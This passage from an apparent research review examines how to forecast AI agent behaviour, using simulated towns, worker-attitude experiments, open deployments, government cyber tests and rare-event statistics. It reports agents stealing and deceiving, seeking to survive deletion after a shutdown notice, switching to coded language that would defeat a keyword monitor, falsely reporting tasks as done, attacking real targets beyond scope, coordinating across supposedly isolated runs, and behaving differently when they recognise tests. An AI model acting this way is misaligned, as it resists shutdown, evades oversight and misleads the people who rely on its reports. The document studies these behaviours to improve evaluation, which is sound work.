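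Readers can use the mixed town to compare how each model behaves among copies of itself with how it behaves among other models. The rates below are crimes as a share of all actions.

| Model | Alone | In the mixed town | Agents in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

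Akkil and colleagues call such changes "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. The drop for Grok is the largest, which could be because an agent whose neighbours don't hit back has fewer fights to continue. In the all-Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back at once, and chains of punches, threats and thefts followed.

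But the two towns differ in more than Grok's neighbours. In the all-Grok town, the 4.6% is an average over ten roles, including the conflict mediator, which the prompt encourages to be confrontational. In the mixed town, Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while a Gemini agent played the mediator. The all-Grok town also lasted only four days, so its rate comes from a short and desperate period. Comparing those three roles over the same days would remove most of this problem, and the published logs should make that possible.

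The number of agents is also very small. One of the three Grok agents committed nine of their ten crimes. The three Gemini agents had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so agents using the same model in the same town differed much more than Gemini's two averages did. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. GPT-5-mini's rates are based on two crimes in one town and five in the other.

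Claude's change attracted the most attention, because its agents broke no rules in the all-Claude town but committed three offences in the mixed town. One agent, Kade, committed all three. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice set fire to the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the all-Claude town. If its chance of an offence per action were the same in both towns, and offences were independent, it would have had about a 26% chance of committing none in the all-Claude town. Because the three offences came from a single quarrel, the absence of offences there is even less surprising. The episode shows that provocation can lead such an agent to retaliate, but it is too little evidence to establish a change in the agent's general tendency to break rules.

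The records are inconsistent. For the mixed town, the paper reports 237 crimes, while the shorter account by Akkil and colleagues reports 352. The 237 includes Kade's threat, although threats are not among the three defined crimes. It also includes 28 arsons by Flora, while a description of the same run gives 56. The higher total is almost 50% above the lower one, which matters to anyone who wants to use this run to forecast the number of crimes in the next.

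According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, concluded that agents became less predictable when they interacted with agents built on other models. The crime rates don't show this, because a model's agents can commit fewer crimes in a mixed town and still behave just as predictably. To measure predictability, the researchers would have to run the mixed town many times and compare the spread of results with that in the single-model towns.

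Nitta also argued that autonomous AI needs a separate safety layer based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system can't perform certain actions. Emergence builds agent systems for businesses, so it could profit from demand for such safeguards. The idea still has merit, since agents can't burn down buildings if the software blocks the command. The results show a need for some safeguard, but they don't test this one, because no town in the study had such a layer.

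### Can anyone forecast the ending after a week?

Akkil and colleagues write that the towns diverged within the first week, that the towns' broad outcomes were essentially fixed by then, and that forecasting from early records therefore looks feasible. Their daily classifier counts, which cover 17 calendar dates, allow a rough check of this claim. The counts include attempts and repeated mentions, so they are higher than the number of crimes.

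| Cumulative flags | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 51 | 244 | 414 (ended) | 414 |
| Gemini | 14 | 90 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 5 | 30 | 127 | 600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 23 | 23 (ended) |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The towns differed early. On the third day, Grok's town had almost three times as many flags as Gemini's and eight times as many as the mixed town. But in two of the five towns, Grok's and GPT-5-mini's, all the agents had died by the end of the first week, so a record of that week already includes the outcome and can't be used to predict it.

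In the other three, important events came after the first week. If the mixed town had continued at its first-week pace, it would have ended with 308 flags instead of 600, and Gemini's with 605 instead of 1,018. The mixed town's worst day was the eleventh, with 162 new flags. According to the company's account, seven of the town's agents died at about the time the steep rise in crime ended, and those deaths probably explain the plateau better than growing restraint does. Mira, one of the two agents behind most of the crimes, had cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In Claude's town, the classifier found nothing for nine days, and all 18 confirmed deceptions came after the first week.

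All the agents in Claude's and Gemini's towns were still alive on day seven, and they survived, as an observer that day would have expected. But a forecast that every living agent would stay alive would have failed for the mixed town, where most agents then died.

A good forecast would also have to beat one that uses only the model's name. The researchers ran each set-up several times and report that the details varied but the broad behaviour stayed the same. They give figures for one representative run of each. If the broad behaviour never varied, anyone who had seen one all-Grok town could predict the ending of the next before it began, with a Brier score of zero. A week of early records could improve the forecast only if towns with the same models sometimes ended differently. Prefix predictors have a similar problem, because they can score well by recognising hard tasks.

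If "several" meant three runs, full agreement would still leave an interval of 44% to 100%, as in *AutoVend*. The researchers made no statistical claims about the ranking of models and did not test any forecast on new runs.

The labels are another difficulty. The researchers assigned each town's broad outcome themselves after the run, and they gave all five towns different labels. Five results in five categories can't show clustering around a few attractors, which is how the researchers describe the outcomes. Their written criteria also fit some towns badly. GPT-5-mini's town is labeled "dysfunction without governance", which requires an intact population, although every agent had died. Fewer than half of the agents remained in Grok's town, GPT-5-mini's town and the mixed town, so all three meet the criterion for "collapse". A count of survivors would have been a better forecasting target,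 because two people would always get the same answer.

The results also cannot be assumed to apply to a provider's other models. The researchers chose cheaper variants, labelled "Fast", "Flash" and "mini", to limit the cost of the long runs, and they warn that flagship models might behave differently. The second study gave some indication of how much difference a newer or larger model can make.

### Towns with unexpected shocks

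Emergence released *Emergence World 2* in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial with seven identical worlds, each with different agents. This time the researchers introduced shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, one shock was a false claim that human lawmakers were about to shut the agents' world down.

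*Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, an article on the Greek site Gazzetta.gr, counts eight worlds instead of seven. The models it lists are newer than those in the first study, and several are larger. Four are American (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), two are Chinese (DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max), and Mistral Medium 3.5 is European.

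Agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. Gazzetta.gr reports that more than 40% to 55% of messages were unintelligible in the Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds. After a ban on contacting outsiders, Claude agents stopped using the word "contact" and carried on in coded language. A monitor that searched for that word would have stopped working after the ban.

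To tell whether the shocks made the agents less predictable, researchers would need to compare these worlds with similar ones that had no shocks. Barkley reports how agents reacted to the shocks but gives no such comparison. Researchers could make one by saving a world on day eight, restarting 20 copies from that point, sending the false shutdown notice to ten of them, and comparing how widely the endings vary in the two groups. Comparing one world before and after a shock isn't enough, because the agents in every world had developed their own way of speaking by the end, and their language and relationships may have been changing anyway.

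Nitta's team reportedly found that more advanced models behaved less predictably. The evidence mentioned is that the three models the team considers most advanced communicated least transparently. However, opaque language does not necessarily mean unpredictable behaviour. In one world, agents used a phrase about the ledger remembering who did what almost 5,000 times in 16 days. Nobody could have guessed the phrase in advance, but after a few days anyone could have predicted that it would appear again the next morning.

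The two studies together also provide a small test of forecasting from a model's provider. In the first study, an all-Grok town died out within four days. *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that its Grok world ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate, and that every other world lasted more than two weeks. A forecaster who expected newer models to repeat the results of their providers' earlier ones would have been right about Grok 4.3 but wrong about GPT-5.5, which did not fail as GPT-5-mini had. The provider's name alone is therefore an unreliable guide, but two forecasts are too few to show how unreliable it is.

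### Repetitive work and stated attitudes

In the towns, so many things happen at once that it is hard to tell which experience changed an agent. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) used a much shorter and simpler experiment to isolate one kind of experience. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. Half of the agents had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. The other half had to revise five or six times because the manager kept rejecting adequate work, saying only that it did not fully meet the requirements.

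They also varied three other conditions independently. Pay was either equal or made unequal by performance, a coin flip or a rule that favoured a system run by humans. The manager was either respectful or curt. Some agents also learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced. Two kinds of work, four pay schemes, two managers and two levels of threat made 32 combinations. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions, an average of 115 per combination, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran three independent series of sessions with Claude.

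After the task, each agent answered a political questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. The results in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* show that agents expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system after the repetitive work. The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest effect was for Claude, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of −0.6. This is the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group,

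d = (mean after repetitive work − mean after light work) / standard deviation.

If answers in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a value of −0.6 means that a randomly chosen agent from the repetitive condition would express less faith than one from the light condition about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the work had no effect. With so many sessions, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the work a Claude agent had done is still, on its own, a poor predictor of its individual answers.

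Claude also became more supportive of redistribution, labour unions and fair treatment of models by AI companies, but the other two models did not. Pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement had no large effects on any model, which surprised the researchers. Most people would probably have expected an unfair coin flip or a threat to matter more than a dull revision.

However, the repetitive condition involved more messages, more rejection and less useful feedback than the light one, so it is unclear from the study which of these changed the answers. A group that went through six rounds with clear, helpful comments would separate the effects of the work's length and the manager's handling of it.

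Many agents keep notes for later sessions, so a change in one session could affect the next. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a short note for a future copy that would work in a different setting. They then gave these notes to new agents, all of which did the light work. On average, agents given notes from the repetitive condition expressed less faith in the system than agents given notes from the light condition.

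The notes mostly described the work and rarely mentioned politics, and one included the advice to ["remember the feeling of having no voice"]. The new agents may simply have responded to a complaint in their input, as they might have if a person had written it. Either way, an operator could find that two grocery agents with the same model, tools and instructions behave differently on day 20 because one spent ten days dealing with rejected orders and wrote about it in its notebook.

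The post describes the follow-up as preliminary. A more general limitation is that the agents only answered questions about their attitudes, sometimes showing signs that they recognised the situation as a study, and nobody checked whether they did their next task differently. The researchers accept that the agents may have been playing the role of a frustrated worker, a character common in the text that models learn from. They argue that such a role could still affect decisions about insurance claims or job applications, and they plan to test whether it leads agents to neglect or sabotage their work.

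The shift was at least partly regular, since all three models moved in the same direction on legitimacy. If it also affects conduct, an operator could forecast the change from the kind of work an agent has done. The operator could also test the role of the notes by giving them to identical agents, with the complaints removed for some.

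## Observed deployments and the rates of rare actions

Researchers who simulate a town choose its prices, laws and inhabitants, and they can rerun it. They can't repeat an open deployment under the same conditions, because the agents deal with real people and live websites. Observers have followed agents in open deployments for more than a year and noticed recurring habits. To forecast from these observations, an evaluator also has to know how many runs passed without incident, and few of these projects have counted them.

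### A village and a laboratory

In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, agents pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own virtual computer and memory files, and all of them share a group chat. *Season 1 Recap* (Tekofsky) reports that four agents raised $2,000 in the first season, which lasted 30 days, while members of the public talked to them in the chat. Kozobarich, who wrote *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project for over a year as an outside observer.

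In 2026, the organisers gave newer models the same goal and a similar number of working hours. The agents built several websites and a promotional video but raised less money, according to *More capable AI, less money raised*. The post also describes a characteristic style for each model family. Sonnet models, for example, kept writing outlandish marketing strategies. An earlier post listed on AI Digest's *Village blog* calls an OpenAI model the most polite, cheerful and eloquent.

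Habits that last from one version to the next would be useful for forecasting, but the observers knew which model had written each message, so they may have been more likely to notice the habits they expected, such as flamboyance in Sonnet. A stricter test would be to remove the names from a new season's logs and ask readers to identify the models. The drop in donations doesn't show that newer models are worse fundraisers, because the agents also worked with full autonomy the second time, and the organisers suspect that an AI-run fundraiser had lost some of its novelty.

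In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for failures. They ran six agents around the clock for two weeks, with email, long-term memory and unrestricted access to a command line. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. In the first of eleven published cases, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email account. The researcher approved this twice, and the agent lost access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

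The cases show that such failures can happen, which was the study's aim. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. They selected the cases, the participants were trying to cause trouble, and the set-up went against the software's security advice not to let strangers talk to an agent. The two models also ran on different servers with different owners, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of its surroundings.

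To the team's surprise, the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, though they could, and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act on their own. People started most of the actions in the study. Faulty software may explain part of this passivity, since scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site meant only for AI agents, offers far more data. It registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the first three and a half days, which included 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments.

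Participation followed a power law with an exponent α of 1.70. In a power law, the share of accounts with at least x contributions falls in proportion to x^−(α−1). At α = 1.70, accounts with at least 100 contributions are about a fifth as common as accounts with at least 10. When α is below 2, the average depends heavily on a few very active accounts and keeps changing as the sample grows. An analyst who forecasts the shape of the distribution quite well could therefore still be badly wrong about the average.

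Human sites have similar distributions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that comments per post on Moltbook were also heavily skewed, with an exponent slightly steeper than the 1.7 to 1.9 reported for people on Reddit. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of interactions grew with the number of accounts at about the same rate as in human networks. Other measures were at or beyond the edge of the human range. Agents formed tight clusters, as people do, but the busiest accounts interacted mostly with quiet ones, whereas in clustered human networks well-connected people tend to know each other.

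The agents' language was less like that of people. Holtz found that 68% of distinct messages contained words about identity and 9% contained phrases such as "my human". He notes that heavy-tailed participation also occurs outside human networks, so finding it on Moltbook is weak evidence that agents socialise as people do.

None of these comparisons has a control group. A new site for agents differs from an established site for people in its age, rules and topics, as well as in who writes the posts. The public records also can't separate an agent's own choices from its owner's prompts, as *Let There Be Claws*, a 2026 network analysis of Moltbook, cautions. For example, an owner who tells 50 agents to promote the same joke creates a pattern that looks like collective behaviour.

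Extrapolating from the first week would also have greatly overestimated the site's growth. After the first few weeks, the number of new agents per week fell by a factor of more than 100, and activity nearly leveled off, declining only slowly.

### What AISI counted

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the 122 runs, that targeted real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

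Ten out of 122 runs is 8%. The 95% interval would be about 4% to 14% if the runs were alike, but they differed by model. AISI gives run counts for two models and attributes both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run, so the other figures follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
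| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The overall figure of 8% does not match the rate in any of these groups. It would have been higher with twice as many runs of Mythos 5, even with no change in behaviour.

The conditions were also unusual because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules, but agents in other runs broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

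A count of violations also depends on what the evaluator considers a violation. OpenAI explains that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, while AISI's intended boundary was the simulated range. AISI acknowledges that it did not tell the agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit their use of the internet. Two evaluators could read the same run and disagree about whether downloading a tool from an unlisted site was a violation.

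GPT-5.6 Sol has a different rate in each of three published counts. It took unsanctioned action in one of the 35 runs above. In a broader set of cybersecurity tests, AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted it in 12.6% of tests. In a simulation published in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, which would give intervals of about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol. The difference would then be fairly clear even with so few runs.

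Astra was flagged less often than Sol in a different simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, reports 34 flags for serious misconduct by Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 6 in 10,000, hundreds of times lower than in AISI's simulation. It is therefore misleading to give a single rate of harmful actions for Astra, or to say that it behaves worse than Sol, without naming the situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

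### When runs communicate

The intervals in the table assume independent runs, but events in one of AISI's runs changed the probabilities in later ones. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

In a much larger case in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

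Treated as 1,200 independent runs, this gives a participation rate of 58% with a margin of three percentage points. But agents that read each other's messages tend to act alike. If the correlation between any two of them were only 0.1, the formula for steps within a run from the section on recurring patterns would give

n_eff = 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

The 1,200 agents would then provide about as much information as ten independent ones, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. To estimate how often such an attack begins, it is safer to count one event rather than 700.

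Communication between agents can also make the number of rare actions harder to predict from their average rate. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring per use, and a company expects a million uses. If the uses are independent, the company should expect about 100 cases, and the count will rarely fall below 80 or exceed 120. Now suppose agents work in groups of 1,000, and either every agent in a group takes the action or none does. The company should still expect 100 cases on average, but there is about a 90% chance that it sees none and about a 10% chance that it sees at least 1,000.

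### The rule of three

If an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 independent runs contain no case of it is

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.905.

If an agent takes a particular action about once in every 10,000 uses, a million uses would produce about 100 cases, but about nine out of ten evaluators who each tested the agent 1,000 times would see none.

The rule of three gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. If the true rate is p, then n clean runs have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

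p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a case of the behaviour, an evaluator can claim only that its rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. That limit still allows up to 3,000 cases in a million uses. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 runs without a case. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same calculation to 100,000 sampled conversations, which have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

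The rule requires independent runs from the conditions of interest. In the example with groups of 1,000, the evaluator would need to observe 3,000 groups without seeing the action to bound the chance that a group acts at 1 in 1,000. She also has to recognise every case. If her monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Anthropic searched for rare events on a much larger scale after its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This suggests that such incidents were rare, but finding four out of four leaves a 95% interval of 51% to 100% for the share of incidents such a search detects. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the rate within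 that partner's tests must have been higher than four in 9.2 million.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. Some inputs are much riskier than others, so the researchers, from Anthropic and elsewhere, measured an elicitation probability for each input, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This measure can distinguish two inputs that both produced safe-looking responses, when one has a 1% chance of a bad response and the other has a chance of one in a billion.

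Suppose the shopkeeper saves the state of the grocery on 1,000 different mornings and restarts the agent many times from each. She wants to know how likely it is to empty the till on the worst morning out of 100,000. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and let ψ(n) be the score that only one input in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line,

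ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 mornings has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 mornings, and doing so once more gives 13% for the worst of 100,000.

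The team tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting only the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

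The researchers also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for different kinds of assistant and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. They note that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

Two assumptions limit the method's use for long runs. The test inputs must come from the same distribution as the later ones, so a strike that makes every delivery late would invalidate the shopkeeper's line. The method also needs accurate elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues could often compute these from the probabilities the model assigned to a particular text. No single text defines failure in a month of trading, and estimating a 0.1% risk for one saved morning would take thousands of restarts.

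### When a model can recognise a test

More test runs don't help if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily a model can tell the two apart. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Separately, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

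| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting a scorer | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows only what the model can detect when someone asks. The much lower figures in the second column suggest that during ordinary work the model often doesn't consider the question, or at least doesn't write it down.

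A hypothetical grocery agent shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it misleads suppliers on 0.1% of the days it takes for a test and 2% of the days it takes for real. If it classifies 99% of test days and 5% of real days as tests, the two rates are

test: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%,
real use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%.

The real rate is 16 times the measured rate, and a million more test days would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

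A test rate could also be higher than the rate in ordinary use, because an agent that treats its surroundings as fictional may do things it would not do to real people. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the open internet. AISI is unsure how much of its agents' behaviour came from a belief that the targets were part of an exercise.

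### Forecasts checked after release

To make tests look more like real use, Williams and colleagues took records of users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model counted the replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader counted such replies in real traffic, so the team could compare the forecast rates with the actual ones. The new model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

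Researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method slightly after the model's release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others would also get a high correlation.

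The simulation is better judged by whether it predicted changes. Where both methods could be compared and the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts. But Williams and colleagues had also planned a comparison with the prediction that the new model would have the old model's rates, and the simulation did no better than that overall. It was closer to the real rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. An evaluator could reasonably start from the previous rate and use a simulation to look for large departures from it.

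The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimates that without these differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

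That is a serious problem for agents, which depend on tools at almost every step. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasts with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates, but errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviours most connected with agents than for the rest. Williams and colleagues made some progress on simulating tools, using about 120,000 records of coding agents used inside OpenAI. They had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original files and past replies. When a model was then asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. Without the files and past replies, it had chosen the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. However, these simulations replaced only the agent's last turn, not a week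 of its work.

Simulations are still unlikely to include very rare failures, even in ordinary conversation. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which requires knowing in advance which situations are risky. Suppose strikes affect 1% of the grocery's days, and the agent misleads a supplier on 2% of those days and never on others. The overall rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 randomly chosen days would contain 0.2 cases on average. If half of the 1,000 days were strike days, the shopkeeper could expect ten cases. She could then multiply the 2% rate she observed on strike days by their 1% share of all days to get the overall rate.

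Developers may not discover the dangers of long runs until agents are in use. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use within the company, and that Anthropic had found long runs with network access hard to test in so short a time.

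## Designing an evaluation when exact outcomes cannot be predicted

When an evaluator can't predict an agent's exact path, she chooses an outcome broad enough to forecast, runs the agent many times from varied initial conditions, and records a probability for that outcome. She then scores the forecast on new runs against a simple baseline, and repeats the procedure whenever the model or environment changes. The agent can still perform badly in some months even if the forecast is good, so she also needs limits that hold in every run and a way to detect when the old evidence no longer applies.

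### A claim that new runs can refute

"The grocery agent is 85% reliable" is too vague to test. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require such a claim to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. The shopkeeper could instead claim that her agent, with a named model version, fixed instructions and six tools, will end about 85% of 30-day months with at least $2,000 in cash and stock and without breaking any rules. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even when the final result is right. They count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide and asks a person.

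She should choose this target before the runs begin, because if she tracked eleven indicators, as in *Emergence World*, she could probably find one that matched her forecast.

The initial conditions should vary as they do in real months, so the evaluator draws new delivery delays, demand and opening stock for the simulated markets. Suppose the results of two months in the same market have a correlation of 0.2. Ten months in each of four markets then give as much information as 40/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 14 independent runs, while one month in each of 40 markets gives as much as 40. Two months in each of 20 markets give as much as 33, and also let the evaluator estimate the correlation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rankings of agents. Evaluators estimate how much each source of variation contributes, then project how reliable a larger design would be before running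 it.

### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the agent succeeds in 34 of 40 simulated months, each in its own market. The shopkeeper forecasts an 85% chance of success for each new month, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 93% for the true rate. Her baseline is 70%, the success rate of the agent's previous version. Before starting the new runs, she records the forecast, the baseline, the definition of success and the number of runs, so that she can't adjust them to suit the results.

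Of 20 new months, 17 succeed. The forecast's Brier score is

(17 × 0.15² + 3 × 0.85²)/20 = 0.1275,

and the baseline's is 0.15. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes:

skill = 1 − 0.1275/0.15 = 15%.

A few months either way would have changed the result considerably.

| Successes in 20 new months | Brier score, 85% forecast | Brier score, 70% baseline | Skill |
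|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.233 | 0.210 | −11% |
| 16 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 4% |
| 17 | 0.128 | 0.150 | 15% |
| 19 | 0.058 | 0.110 | 48% |

Twenty runs are too few to reliably tell a success rate of 85% from one of 70%. If the true rate were the baseline's 70%, the 85% forecast would beat the baseline in about 24% of such tests, because it needs only 16 successes to do so. If the true rate were 85%, the forecast would lose to the baseline in about 17% of tests. The 20 new runs alone give an interval of 64% to 95%, which includes both figures. She would need roughly 70 new runs to have a 90% chance of telling 85% from 70%, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

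Giving every month the same forecast also doesn't show which months are riskier. Suppose ten of the original 40 months included a strike, and the agent succeeded in five of those and in 29 of the other 30. If these rates hold and strikes remain as common, forecasting 50% for strike months and 97% for the rest gives an expected Brier score of about 0.087, a third lower than the 0.1275 for forecasting 85% every month. If strikes affect only one month in 20, the overall forecast should be 94% instead of 85%. But the 50% figure comes from only ten runs, and its interval is 24% to 76%.

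### Bounds that need no model of the agent

The shopkeeper may also want to know how much the next run could cost. Suppose the most expensive of 39 earlier runs cost $310 in model provider fees. If these runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities don't depend on their order, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the most expensive. The next run therefore has at least a 39/40, or 97.5%, chance of costing $310 or less.

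Conformal prediction generalises this argument. With n earlier runs, the next run's cost is at or below the k-th lowest earlier cost with probability at least k/(n + 1). For a 90% bound, she can use the 36th lowest of the 39 costs. For a 99% bound, she needs at least 99 runs. The method requires no theory of how the agent works, but it does not show how far above $310 the exceptions might go.

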